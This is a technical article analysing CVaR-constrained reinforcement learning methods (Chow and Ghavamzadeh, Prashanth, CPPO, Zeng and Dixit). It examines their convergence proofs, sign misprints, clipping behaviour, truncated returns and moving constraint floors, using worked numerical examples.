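The 2014 proof has weaknesses where it combines the time-scales. As Chow and colleagues explain, the standard two-speed theorem requires the fast variable's resting point to be a Lipschitz function of the slow variable, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the slow variable's change. Chow and Ghavamzadeh argue that the VaR meets this condition because the probability of each episode is Lipschitz in θ, but that doesn't follow. With finitely many states and actions, episode costs come from a fixed list of values, and θ changes only their probabilities. Apart from flat stretches of F, the best threshold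 is always a value on this list, so it can only stay the same or jump, as it did from 30 to 60 in the ten-episode example. If costs vary continuously and have a positive density at the VaR, the threshold can move smoothly, but that case is outside the theorem's finite setting.

The same claim about how θ and η respond to λ appears in the proof. In the earlier example with a steady and a risky policy, the preferred policy changes at λ = 2/9, and the multiplier never converges.

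A stationary point, where the gradient is zero, need not be a local minimum. To rule out one that isn't, the proof restarts the descent from a better point nearby and assumes that it returns to the same place, but it may go elsewhere. Suppose the robot that steers around a post has equally good routes on both sides. By symmetry, the gradient can be zero at θ = 0, where the robot hits the post, but a descent that starts slightly to one side moves away from that point. Sampling noise usually pushes an algorithm off such points, but proving this takes a separate argument.

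These gaps don't mean that the method fails in practice. Chow and colleagues tested it on a buyer who must decide when to accept a price that doubles or halves at random. They limited the CVaR at α = 0.95 to 3 and used N = 500,000 episodes, about 25,000 of which lay in the tail. Adding the constraint lowered the learned policy's CVaR from 4.464 to 2.000 and raised its mean cost from 1.177 to 1.997.

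The constrained policy meets the limit with much room to spare. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality. At a saddle point, however, a constraint with room to spare must have a multiplier of zero, so the policy must be a local minimum of the mean cost alone. A mean cost of 1.997 would be a very poor local minimum when 1.177 is possible. The other explanation is that training hadn't converged.

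Their second test, on choosing advertisements, is harder to interpret. The return is the discounted number of clicks over 15 steps, and the constraint requires the worst 5% of returns to average at least 0.12. Under the constrained policy, the worst 5% reportedly averaged 0.126, and the mean return was 0.287. But with γ = 0.98, one click adds at least 0.75 to the return, so a mean of 0.287 implies no clicks in over 60% of episodes. The worst 5% should then average exactly zero, so the reported 0.126 doesn't fit the stated definition and is weak evidence that the method met the constraint.

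### A running budget

The trajectory-based algorithm has to wait for complete episodes, and its gradient estimates are noisy when episodes are long. Both papers therefore add actor-critic versions, in which a learned value function (the critic) allows the policy to change after every step. To make this possible, they give the agent an extra state variable s, a budget that starts at η and shrinks with every cost c:

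$$s_0 = \eta,\qquad s_{t+1} = \frac{s_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

With γ = 1 and η = 30, costs of 20 and 40 take the budget s from 30 to 10 and then to −30. The shortfall of 30 is the hinge penalty, which the algorithm adds at the end of the episode with weight λ/(1 − α). This turns the tail constraint into an ordinary final cost. The budget also gives the policy information it may need, since Chow and colleagues cite a result by Bäuerle and Ott that an optimal policy can depend on the time and the accumulated cost as well as the current state.

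Adding a critic brings the number of updates to four, and the critic's is the fastest. The convergence theorem for this version assumes that the algorithm samples states and actions from a discounted distribution, in which later steps count for less. Simply running the policy doesn't produce such samples, and Chow and colleagues leave convergence with samples from ordinary runs to future work.

### Prashanth's separate estimates

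Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, treats the same constrained problem but separates measuring the tail from optimising the policy. The first algorithm in the paper updates after every single episode. It keeps the threshold η and a running CVaR estimate, ψ:

$$\begin{aligned}
\eta &\leftarrow \eta - \zeta_1\left(1 - \frac{\mathbf{1}\{C\ge\eta\}}{1-\alpha}\right),\\
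\psi &\leftarrow \psi - \zeta_2\left(\psi - \eta - \frac{(C-\eta)^+}{1-\alpha}\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The threshold moves fastest, followed by ψ, the policy, and then the multiplier, which changes in proportion to ψ − d. Chow and Ghavamzadeh don't need ψ because they compute the violation from each batch. With only one episode per update, the running average ψ smooths out much of the noise.

The threshold steps in Prashanth's algorithm and in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's differ by a factor of λ. At α = 0.9, Prashanth's threshold falls by ζ₁ after an episode whose cost is below η and rises by 9ζ₁ after one whose cost is at least η. The two movements balance when one episode in ten reaches the threshold. In Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm, the single-episode steps are λζ_η and 9λζ_η, because the update differentiates the whole Lagrangian, in which λ multiplies every term that contains η. The journal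 version keeps this factor. While λ is positive, it changes how fast the threshold moves but not where it settles. At λ = 0, Chow and Ghavamzadeh's threshold stops moving, while Prashanth's still follows the costs.

Prashanth only outlines the convergence proof and reports no experiments. The derived gradient is a more reliable basis for an implementation than the pseudocode, which appears to contain an error. In the penalty for a tail episode, the pseudocode replaces that episode's cost with a running average of all costs. This average is normally below the VaR, so the penalty becomes negative and the policy step makes tail episodes more likely.

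A second version uses batches and two time-scales. The batch size must grow without limit, because a constant batch size would leave a lasting bias in the estimates. To speed up estimation when α is close to 1, Prashanth also proposes importance sampling, which generates tail episodes more often and reweights them. The reweighting uses only the policy's action probabilities instead of the full episode probabilities, and Prashanth leaves open whether this preserves convergence.

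### Constant learning rates and Adam

Deep reinforcement learning code often uses constant learning rates, which break two of the conditions above. The sum of their squares is infinite, and the ratio of two constant rates never approaches zero. As a result, the slower variables keep moving while the threshold adjusts, and sampling noise keeps affecting the updates.

Kwon, Dotson and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, study pairs of linear updates with constant step sizes. The variables converge to a stable joint distribution rather than a point. Their average error grows in proportion to both step sizes, while each variable's variance depends on its own step size. With nonlinear updates, the variables should likewise reach only a neighbourhood of the solution, according to *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*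 (2026).

*Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) finds an error with terms proportional to each step size and another proportional to the square of the slow step divided by the fast one. Averaging over time doesn't remove this error. The analysis assumes that the data come from a process the variables can't influence. In reinforcement learning, θ determines which episodes occur, so the formula doesn't carry over directly.

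Adam, an optimiser common in deep learning, departs further from the theorems, which require each step to be a scheduled step size times the sum of the true gradient and noise that averages to zero. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 1,000 times another's, both still move at about the same speed. The noise affects both the numerator and the denominator, so the average step need not be proportional to the true gradient.

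Adam can change where the threshold settles. At α = 0.9, the threshold's gradient in Prashanth's update is 1 after an episode whose cost is below the threshold and −9 after one whose cost is above it. If Adam used only the current gradient, both would produce steps of the same size, and the threshold would settle at the median cost instead of the 90% quantile. Adam normally averages over many past gradients, which makes this distortion much smaller, but the convergence theorems do not bound it. Giving the threshold a higher learning rate than the policy reproduces the intended order of speeds, but does not guarantee that the threshold converges to the VaR.

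## How the penalty enters a clipped policy step

CPPO places the threshold and multiplier updates of Chow and Ghavamzadeh around a PPO step. These are hard to combine because PPO reuses each batch for many gradient steps, but the gradient formula for the hinge penalty holds only for the policy that collected the episodes.

### CPPO line by line

Ying and colleagues use the negative return, −D, as the episode cost, rather than a separate safety cost. The hinge penalty is therefore (ν − D)⁺, the amount by which an episode's return falls short of the return threshold ν.

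Each iteration starts by running the current policy for N episodes. The algorithm computes each episode's return and estimates an advantage Â for every action. It then updates the threshold ν by Chow and Ghavamzadeh's rule, with the direction reversed for returns. The threshold falls if more than a fraction 1 − α of the episodes have returns of ν or less, and rises if a smaller fraction do.

The policy update comes next. Ying and colleagues print it as

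$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \zeta_\theta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi_i)\,\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}(\nu-D_i)^+ + \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\nabla_\theta\min\bigl(r_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\,g(\epsilon,\hat A_{i,t})\bigr)\right],$$

where ξ_i is the i-th episode and T its length. The function g is a shorthand from OpenAI's manual page. It equals (1 + ε)Â for a positive advantage and (1 − ε)Â for a negative one, which makes the minimum identical to PPO's clipped term.

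The method then adjusts the multiplier according to the estimated violation of the floor β, as in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm. It also updates the critic V to bring its predictions closer to the observed returns. Before the next iteration, Ying and colleagues reset β from the returns in the batch, so the limit changes during training.

For a fixed threshold and multiplier, the intended policy step maximises the expected value of

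$$u(D) = D - \frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}(\nu-D)^+.$$

Each unit of return counts once above ν and 1 + λ/(1 − α) times below it, which is six times at α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. Suppose one route always returns 80, and another returns 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher mean return, 90, but with ν = 80 its average u is 50, compared with 80 for the first, so the first scores higher on the penalised objective.

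### Misprints and a version for separate costs

Two signs in Ying and colleagues' pseudocode are wrong. The Lagrangian contains −J, so the gradient of the reward term should have a minus sign inside the bracket of the descent step. The printed update has a plus sign there, and following it would make good actions less likely. The derivation in the same paper has the correct sign. The printed critic update moves V up the gradient of its squared error, so if V predicts 50 and the observed return is 60, the update lowers the prediction.

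The pseudocode also doesn't keep the multiplier λ from going negative, although the problem requires λ ≥ 0. A negative λ would reward bad episodes and push the threshold away from the quantile.

The reward term is an average over all NT time steps, while the hinge term is an average over N episodes, and log P_θ(ξ) contains a sum over the T steps of an episode. Relative to the reward, the penalty therefore has T times the weight that the Lagrangian gives it, or 1,000 times for a 1,000-step episode. A learned multiplier can compensate by settling at a value T times smaller, but a starting value or learning rate chosen for the Lagrangian would be far too large.

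With these points corrected, CPPO also works for a separate episode cost C and a limit d. The threshold and multiplier updates are then exactly those of Chow and Ghavamzadeh, including the projection that keeps λ from falling below zero. The policy and critic updates are as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\theta &\leftarrow \theta - \zeta_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\left(-L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,H(\theta)\right),\\
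\phi &\leftarrow \phi - \zeta_\phi\,\nabla_\phi\,\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\bigl(V_\phi(s_{i,t})-\hat R_{i,t}\bigr)^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Here φ stands for the critic's parameters and R̂ for the return observed from a state onwards. H(θ) is the penalty term. With h_i = (C_i − η)⁺ as the hinge penalty of episode i, CPPO's version, averaged over time steps, is

$$H(\theta)=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t} h_i\,\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

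The form of H matters more when the cost is separate from the return. The reward term and the penalty can then conflict, because an episode can earn a high return and still fall in the tail of the cost distribution. When the cost is the negative return, both terms favour higher returns.

### Reusing a batch without the probability ratio

Ying and colleagues' published algorithm takes only one policy step per batch. In that case all probability ratios are 1, so the clip has no effect, and for a given threshold the gradient of H is unbiased. The clip matters only if the policy takes several steps on the same batch, as it does by default in the OpenAI code that CPPO is based on.

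From the second step on, the gradient of H is biased because the batch was sampled from the old policy and H does not correct for the change in policy. Suppose a task has one decision, in which the old policy takes a risky action with probability 0.2, and this action always leads to a penalty of 50. If the current policy takes it with probability p, the expected penalty is 50p, and its slope in the log-odds of the action is 50p(1 − p). The slope of H is 0.2 × 50 × (1 − p) = 10(1 − p). Both slopes are 8 at p = 0.2. When p falls to 0.05, the correct slope falls to 2.4, but the slope of H rises to 9.5, which is too steep by a factor of 1/r = 4.

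The error is worse for simulated robots, which usually draw their actions from a normal distribution around a mean that the network computes. The gradient of the log-probability is proportional to the distance between the mean and the penalised action. If this distance starts at half a standard deviation and repeated steps increase it to three, the push from H becomes six times as strong. With the probability ratio included, it would have shrunk to about 8% of its initial strength, because the policy now rarely takes that action.

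Schulman and colleagues call repeated steps on the advantage-weighted log-probability loss "not well-justified" and report that such steps often produce destructively large policy updates. CPPO's hinge term is the same kind of loss, with a penalty in place of the advantage.

The clip on the reward term doesn't limit the hinge term. Once a bad action has become 20% less likely, the reward term stops reducing its probability, but the hinge term continues to reduce it.

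The hinge term can outweigh an action's advantage. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and a penalty weight of 1. At r = 1, the reward term pushes the action's probability up with strength 2 and the hinge term pushes it down with strength 1, so the action becomes more likely. If gradients from other time steps have reduced r to 0.4, the reward term pushes with strength 0.8 and the hinge term still pushes with strength 1. The probability then keeps falling, even though the advantage is larger than the penalty. The early stop in OpenAI's code gives some protection because it responds to divergence between the two policies, whatever the cause.

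CPPO's hinge term also has no baseline. Subtracting a constant from every penalty leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the score function averages to zero, and it usually makes the estimate less noisy. But here a constant achieves little. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(\mathbb{E}[h])^2 \le P(h>0)\,\mathbb{E}[h^2],$$

so subtracting the mean can reduce the mean square of the penalties by at most the share of episodes that have one. That is about 10% when α = 0.9 and the threshold is at the VaR. For the ten episodes from before, at α = 0.8 and η = 30, the penalties are 30, 70 and eight zeros. Subtracting their mean of 10 lowers the mean square from 580 to 480.

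### A clip that works in the wrong direction

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit train a four-legged robot with a modified CPPO. They include the probability ratio in the hinge term and clip it. With their symbols converted, and h now computed from the return threshold, their loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(r\hat A,\;g(\epsilon,\hat A)\bigr)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(rh,\;g(\delta,h)\bigr)\right],$$

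where δ is a separate clipping threshold for the penalty. The reward term has the minus sign that is missing from CPPO's pseudocode. The ratio removes the bias in the earlier example: at p = 0.05, the gradient of rh has the correct strength of 2.4.

The second minimum is a mistake, at least as printed. A penalty h is never negative, so g(δ, h) is always (1 + δ)h, and the term becomes min(rh, (1 + δ)h). Schulman and colleagues take a minimum because they maximise their objective, and the minimum makes it a pessimistic estimate. A penalty is something to minimise, so the pessimistic estimate is the larger of the two values:

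$$\max\bigl(rh,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,h\bigr).$$

PPO's own formula leads to the same expression if we treat −h as an advantage, since −min(−x, −y) = max(x, y). For h = 50 and δ = 0.2, the two forms give:

| Ratio r | rh | Printed minimum | Its gradient | Cautious maximum | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 65 | 60 | none | 65 | lowers r |
| 1.0 | 50 | 50 | lowers r | 50 | lowers r |
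| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | lowers r | 40 | none |

At r = 1.3, an action from a bad episode has become 30% more likely. The penalty should lower its probability here, but the printed form has zero gradient. At r = 0.5, the action is already half as likely as before, yet the printed form still lowers its probability. The cautious form lowers the probability at r = 1.3 and has zero gradient once r is below 0.8.

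The practical harm is probably limited. Every ratio starts at 1, where both forms have the same gradient. Below 1, the printed form never cuts off the gradient, but the gradient shrinks in proportion to r. Above 1 + δ, the action goes unpenalized only until the next batch, when the ratio starts from 1 again. Zeng and Dixit's code may also have the right direction, in which case only the equation is wrong.

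Other recent papers give the cautious form. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) limits the average cost and uses a minimum for the reward advantage and a maximum for the cost advantage. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same maximum in its clipped cost term.

### Clipping does not bound the size of the penalty

Zeng and Dixit give a specific reason for the clip. It should prevent extreme tail returns from "producing unbounded penalty gradients" when the tail is small. Clipping the ratio can't do this in either form. Wherever the clip is inactive, the gradient of the penalty term for one action is

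$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,r\,h\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

which is proportional to h. At the first step on each batch, r = 1 and the clip is inactive for every action. An episode with a penalty of 5,000 then pushes 100 times as hard as one with a penalty of 50. With a tail of 5%, the factor 1/(1 − α) multiplies each of them by 20. The clip only affects later steps, when the ratios have moved.

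Zeng and Dixit's upper bound on the multiplier, λ_max, limits one factor in this expression but not h. Normalising the penalties would limit h as well. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rescales its advantage estimates to approximately a standard normal distribution in every task. The same rescaling would turn the ten episodes' penalties of 0, 30 and 70 into about −0.46, 0.91 and 2.74. But the rescaled penalties would not reflect how severe the tail is. If every cost and the threshold doubled, they would stay the same, and only the multiplier could respond.

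Clipping single-step ratios also doesn't limit how much the probability of a whole episode changes, because that probability is multiplied by the product of all the ratios in the episode. If each of 1,000 actions becomes 1% more likely, every ratio stays well below a limit of 1.2, but the episode becomes about 21,000 times more likely. The terms rh therefore match the true change in the expected penalty only to first order around the old policy.

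### Truncated returns

CPPO needs the return of a complete episode. Zeng and Dixit simulate 2,048 robots in parallel and consider it inefficient to run each one until its episode ends. They stop after T steps and let the value function estimate the rest:

$$\tilde D = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^T V(s_T).$$

PPO does the same when it estimates advantages from short segments. In the hinge penalty, however, the replacement changes the risk that the constraint measures. V(s_T) is an average over everything that could happen after step T, so it leaves out the variation among those outcomes. Even with a perfect value function, Jensen's inequality gives

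$$(\nu-\tilde D)^+ \le \mathbb{E}\left[(\nu-D)^+ \mid \text{first } T \text{ steps}\right].$$

The average hinge penalty is therefore too low for every threshold, and the tail looks safer than it is, unless the rest of the episode is predictable or keeps the return on one side of the threshold. Suppose the first T steps contribute a normally distributed return with a standard deviation of 10, and the remaining steps contribute an independent, normally distributed return with a standard deviation of 20 that can't be predicted from the state at T. At α = 0.9, the worst 10% of full returns average 39.2 below the mean, compared with only 17.5 for truncated returns.

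How much this matters for a walking robot depends on how early signs of a fall appear. If the robot is already stumbling at step T, a good value function gives that state a low value, which lowers D̃, but if it will trip over an obstacle two seconds later, D̃ includes only the average chance of such a fall. With γ = 0.99 and a 50-step segment (one second at the robot's 50 commands per second), the value estimate has a weight of 0.605, so if the reward were constant, about 60% of D̃ would come from the value function and 40% from observed rewards. The value function may also be least accurate in rare, dangerous states, because it was trained on few of them.

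Another difficulty is that a robot may be off balance at the start of a segment that begins mid-episode, in which case its D̃ will probably be low whatever it does next. The tail then contains many segments that began in bad states, and the penalty falls on actions that did little to cause those states.

### Every action gets the same penalty

In both algorithms, all actions in a tail episode receive the same h. If a robot walks well for 900 steps and then makes a mistake and falls, the update makes its first 900 actions less likely along with the mistake. On average this doesn't harm the good actions, because they also occur in episodes without a penalty. The gradient is correct in expectation when the threshold is fixed and the policy is still the one that collected the data, but it is noisy.

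Suppose one of 1,000 actions caused the failure and the other 999 were irrelevant. If the score terms are independent and about equally large, the irrelevant ones add up to a random sum about 32 times as large as the useful term, since √999 ≈ 32. Averaging this noise down to the size of the useful term takes about 1,000 tail episodes, or 10,000 episodes overall at α = 0.9. A 50-step segment has only 49 irrelevant actions, and their sum is about seven times as large as the useful term. Truncation makes the responsible action easier to find but distorts the tail.

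Only tail episodes contribute to the penalty, which Tangri and Calliess express as an effective sample size of (1 − α)N. With the default settings in OpenAI's code, a batch has 4,000 time steps, which is only four episodes if each runs to the maximum of 1,000 steps. At α = 0.9, about 66% of such batches would contain no tail episode, so their penalty would be zero if the threshold were at the VaR. The whole penalty would then come from the remaining batches. Zeng and Dixit use 2,048 robots, so a 25% tail contains about 512 segments.

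Some of the noise can easily be removed by subtracting the penalty incurred before each action from that action's weight. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because an action can't affect earlier costs. Suppose η = 30 and an episode has costs of 20 at step 100, 40 at step 500 and 10 at step 800. The final penalty is 40, of which 30 was already incurred after step 500, so later actions could have a weight of 10 instead of 40. Neither CPPO's pseudocode nor Zeng and Dixit's loss includes this correction.

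Chow and Ghavamzadeh's running budget allows a more complete solution. A second critic could learn to predict the final hinge penalty from the current state and the remaining budget. The change in this prediction from one step to the next would measure how much each action contributed to the penalty, and PPO could use it as it uses reward advantages. The critic would need the budget because the same collision adds nothing to the tail term if the episode stays below the threshold, but counts in full if the episode is already above it.

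Constraints on average cost don't have this difficulty, since average costs add up over time steps. Belouadah and colleagues train an ordinary cost critic and compute a cost advantage for each action. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) keeps a CVaR constraint but applies it to the costs of individual states and actions. The penalty then becomes part of the reward at each time step, and any version of PPO can optimise it unmodified. But this constraint limits costs in the worst time steps rather than in the worst episodes. An episode might accumulate a high total cost from 1,000 small costs without any step falling in the tail.

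### Training stability in practice

Ying and colleagues compared CPPO with other methods on five simulated robots, with ten training runs each. One was a neural network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm, which has a CVaR constraint but takes plain policy gradient steps. Its average return was 929 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and 7 on Ant, a four-legged robot, while CPPO reached 3,681 and 3,515. Plain policy gradient without a constraint did about as badly as the constrained version, with 897 and 13, so CPPO's large gain comes mostly from PPO's way of updating the policy.

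The comparison with PPO is much closer. CPPO had a higher average return on all five robots, but the runs varied widely. On HalfCheetah, for example, CPPO averaged 3,681 with a standard deviation of 1,121, while PPO averaged 3,245 with a standard deviation of 947. The difference is more than twice its standard error only on Swimmer, where CPPO averaged 182.5 and PPO 122.0. These results give no evidence that CPPO is less stable than PPO.

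Zeng and Dixit report the opposite for their four-legged robot. They trained each method ten times for 30,000 time steps on flat ground, with randomised joint settings and noisy observations. The tail fraction was 0.25 (α = 0.75). Their CPPO, a version of their method without clipping or truncated returns, was "unstable and slower to converge". Their full method learned more slowly than PPO at first but performed about as well by the end.

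Zeng and Dixit's other two comparisons are with methods that maximise the CVaR directly instead of constraining it. One is the method from *Return Capping* (2025), and the other learns the whole distribution of returns. Zeng and Dixit found that both learned less from successful episodes, because a CVaR objective gives little weight to high returns. A constrained method keeps the ordinary reward term, so it still learns from every episode.

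This experiment supports Zeng and Dixit's combined changes, but it doesn't show which one helped. Their CPPO lacks both the clipped ratio and the truncated returns, and they tested neither change alone. Since the printed clip works in the wrong direction, the improvement may come mainly from the probability ratio, which corrects the bias from repeated steps, or from the shorter segments, which reduce noise. All methods also used the same hyperparameters, which may suit some better than others. The training curves show average return, which measures how well each method learned to walk, not whether it met the CVaR constraint.

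## What the constraint limits when the limit moves

So far, the limit has been a number chosen before training. A constraint such as "the worst 10% of episodes may have an average cost of at most 25" then means the same thing throughout training. Chow and colleagues also set their limit in advance, and in their advertising example it represents a company's annual revenue target. CPPO and the method of Zeng and Dixit instead recompute the floor β in every iteration from the agent's recent returns, which changes what the constraint limits.

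### CPPO's floor

Ying and colleagues set β to the mean return of the worst K of the N episodes in the previous iteration. They choose K/N to be larger than the tail fraction "for reducing the risk".

Suppose ten episodes return 10, 30, 65, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90 and 95, and α = 0.8. The tail is the two worst episodes, which average 20. K must be at least 3, and with K = 3 the floor is (10 + 30 + 65)/3 = 35. If the next batch has the same returns, its tail average is 15 below the floor.

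The same happens with any other returns. Adding better episodes to an average of the worst ones can't lower it, so β is always at least the tail average of the batch it came from. The two are equal only if the K worst returns are all the same. To meet the constraint here, the policy must raise its tail average by 15 in one iteration. If all ten returns rise by 15, it succeeds, but the next floor is 50 and the policy has to gain another 15.

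Adding 1,000 to every return would leave the shortfall at 15. A policy that returns exactly 10 in every episode meets the constraint, while one whose returns run from 1,010 to 1,095 with the same spacing violates it. Once the policy stops changing, the constraint depends on the spread among the lowest returns, not on their level. But the policy step treats β as a constant and is designed to raise low returns rather than to narrow their spread.

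The floor also falls when the policy gets worse. If the tail average drops from 50 to 20, the shortfall is large for one iteration. CPPO then computes β from the worse returns, and the shortfall goes back to 15.

### A floor that follows the quantile

Zeng and Dixit use a moving average of the VaR of the returns:

$$\beta_t = 0.3\,\mathrm{VaR}_t + 0.7\,\beta_{t-1}.$$

Here VaR is the return at the lower (1 − α)-quantile, which is 30 for the ten episodes. VaR is never below the tail average. Zeng and Dixit conclude that their rule keeps the constraint active and gradually moves probability out of the lower tail.

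This is right once returns level off, but the moving average lags while returns are rising. Suppose all ten returns rise by 20 in iteration 2 and by another 10 in iteration 3, then stay the same. The table compares three floors, including a fixed floor of 45 and a moving average that starts at 30. A negative shortfall means the policy meets the constraint.

| Iteration | Tail average | Shortfall, fixed floor | CPPO floor | Shortfall | Moving-average floor | Shortfall |
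|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 35 | −5 | 30 | −10 |
| 3 | 50 | −5 | 55 | 5 | 36 | −14 |
| 4 | 50 | −5 | 65 | 15 | 43.2 | −6.8 |
| 5 | 50 | −5 | 65 | 15 | 48.2 | −1.8 |
| 6 | 50 | −5 | 65 | 15 | 51.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 50 | −5 | 65 | 15 | 59.0 | 9.0 |

The last shortfall approaches 10, the gap between the VaR (60) and the tail average (50). If all returns rise steadily, the policy meets Zeng and Dixit's constraint only while the rise per iteration is at least 0.3 times this gap, or 3 here. CPPO requires a rise of 15. Under both rules, satisfying the constraint means that the tail has recently improved fast enough, not that it has reached a level the user chose.

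Zeng and Dixit say an advantage of their approach is that satisfying the constraint bounds the tail return from below. But with the floor they use, the policy stops satisfying the constraint when it stops improving, unless all its tail returns are equal.

### What happens to the multiplier

With a fixed limit, training can find the multiplier, or penalty weight, that the limit requires. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the multiplier in this way to keep a vehicle's average power within a fixed budget, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* applies the same kind of update to a tail cost with a fixed safety threshold. If such a multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the policy sits at the limit, and the multiplier is the mean return that the agent could gain per unit if the user loosened the limit slightly.

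A moving floor removes this resting point. When returns level off, the shortfall is positive on average, so the multiplier keeps rising. Sampling noise can make the shortfall negative in some batches, but it doesn't change the average. An inaccurate threshold makes the estimated shortfall larger, so the multiplier rises faster.

Zeng and Dixit's algorithm caps λ at λ_max, but CPPO's pseudocode has no cap. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a constant shortfall of 15, λ grows by 0.15 per iteration, or 15 over 100 iterations. Growth slows if the policy evens out its lowest returns, and training may end before λ gets very large.

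To see what the agent then optimises, let T(θ) be the average return of the worst 1 − α of episodes. With the threshold at its best value, the Lagrangian is

$$L = -J(\theta) - \lambda\,T(\theta) + \lambda\beta.$$

The last term doesn't depend on θ. Tangri and Calliess make the same observation about their constant cost limit, which vanishes from the policy gradient. The floor can therefore affect the policy only through λ. Once λ has reached λ_max and stays there, β has no effect at all, and the agent simply maximises

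$$J(\theta) + \lambda_{\max}\,T(\theta).$$

This is a tail penalty with a fixed weight. If λ_max is 1, the mean return and the tail average count equally. Here λ_max sets how much mean return the agent will give up for a better tail, although it looks like a safety stop for the optimiser. The user should choose it with that trade-off in mind.

Without a cap, the weight keeps growing. At λ = 15, the tail average has 15/16 of the total weight, or about 94%. The method then comes close to maximising the CVaR directly, which Zeng and Dixit wanted to avoid.

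A long training run with a moving floor normally ends with the multiplier at its cap, whereas with a fixed limit, a multiplier at its cap is a warning that the policy still violates the constraint.

### Why the authors move the floor

Ying and colleagues consider it "unreasonable to fix β" because the policy improves during training, and Zeng and Dixit give the same reason. On HalfCheetah, CPPO's average return ended at 3,681. A fixed floor of 500 would probably have stopped constraining the policy early on, as the multiplier λ fell to zero and left ordinary PPO. The policy could not have met a floor of 3,000 at first, and λ would have grown for many iterations before the robot could run.

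Experiments with walking robots support the second concern. In *CaT* (2024), ET-MDP, which ends an episode at the first violation, learned nothing. *CaT* suggests that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so the episode ends before the robot receives useful feedback. *CaT*'s own method also failed when it used only strictly enforced constraints. These results show that starting far outside the limits can prevent learning. They don't carry over directly to a multiplier that grows gradually, because the constraints in *CaT* apply to single time steps and cut episodes short.

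A limit can move and still end at a chosen level. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, train legged robots under more than ten limits on average costs. Their method uses logarithmic barriers, which are defined only while the policy is within the limits, and a randomly initialised policy usually isn't. They therefore loosen each limit to

$$d_{\text{now}} = \max\bigl(d,\ \bar C + m\,d\bigr),$$

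where C̄ is the current average cost, d the engineer's limit and m a small margin. With d = 25 and m = 0.1, a policy that costs 200 gets a limit of 202.5. At a cost of 100 the limit is 102.5, and at 20 it is 25. It never goes below 25, however good the policy becomes.

Kim and colleagues use a temporary limit that the current policy always meets, and they stop tightening it at d. CPPO's rule does the reverse, setting a floor that the current policy always falls slightly short of and that has no final value.

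Kim and colleagues' rule doesn't guarantee that the policy's cost falls to d. While the cost is above d, the gap between the cost and the temporary limit is always m·d, so the barrier pushes the cost down equally hard at the start of each update, whether the cost is 200 or 30. If the reward pushes it up harder, the cost can stay above d. The engineer can detect this by comparing the cost with the limit of 25.

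### A lower bound on the mean return

Ying and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a fixed floor. A constraint can only reduce the best achievable mean return, and their Theorem 4 bounds the reduction. Let π_s be the best policy without the constraint, π_c the best policy with it, and M an upper bound on the return of any episode. Then

$$J(\pi_c) \ge \frac{J(\pi_s)-\alpha M}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose α = 0.9, the best mean return is 3,000 and no episode can return more than 3,500. The bound is then (3,000 − 3,150)/0.1 = −1,500. If rewards are never negative, the mean return is already at least 0, so the theorem adds nothing. At α = 0.99 the bound drops to −46,500. The bound is positive only if the best mean return exceeds αM, which is 3,150 at α = 0.9.

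The bound is so low because it allows for an extreme distribution of returns. A policy that returns 3,500 in 90% of episodes and −1,500 in the other 10% has a mean of 3,000, and −1,500 is the lowest tail average possible with that mean and a maximum of 3,500.

The floor β doesn't appear in the bound, although a simpler bound follows from it immediately. The mean of all returns is never below the mean of the worst ones, so any policy that meets the constraint has J ≥ β. The proof itself passes through this inequality. If π_s already meets the constraint, then π_c is just as good and nothing is lost. Together, the two cases give

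$$J(\pi_c) \ge \min\bigl(\beta,\ J(\pi_s)\bigr),$$

which is at least as strong as Theorem 4 whenever β is at or above the theorem's value, −1,500 in the example. With a floor of 2,500, it guarantees a mean return of at least 2,500 instead of −1,500, as long as some policy can meet that floor. If the floor is below −1,500, π_s always meets it, because its tail average can't be lower than −1,500, and the constraint costs nothing.

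Both bounds apply to the best policy for one fixed β. CPPO changes β in every iteration and finds at most a local optimum, so neither bound describes the policy it learns.

### What a real cost limit needs

A moving floor is reasonable if the aim is a more cautious walking robot and no particular return separates safe from unsafe. A user who needs to limit damage has to change several things.

Zeng and Dixit's constraint puts a floor on a reward that adds up nine terms, including speed tracking, torque, joint acceleration and time with the feet in the air. This floor has no physical unit, and a robot can make up for a dangerous tilt by following its speed command more closely. Constraining a separate cost, such as the number of time steps in contact with a hazard, prevents this.

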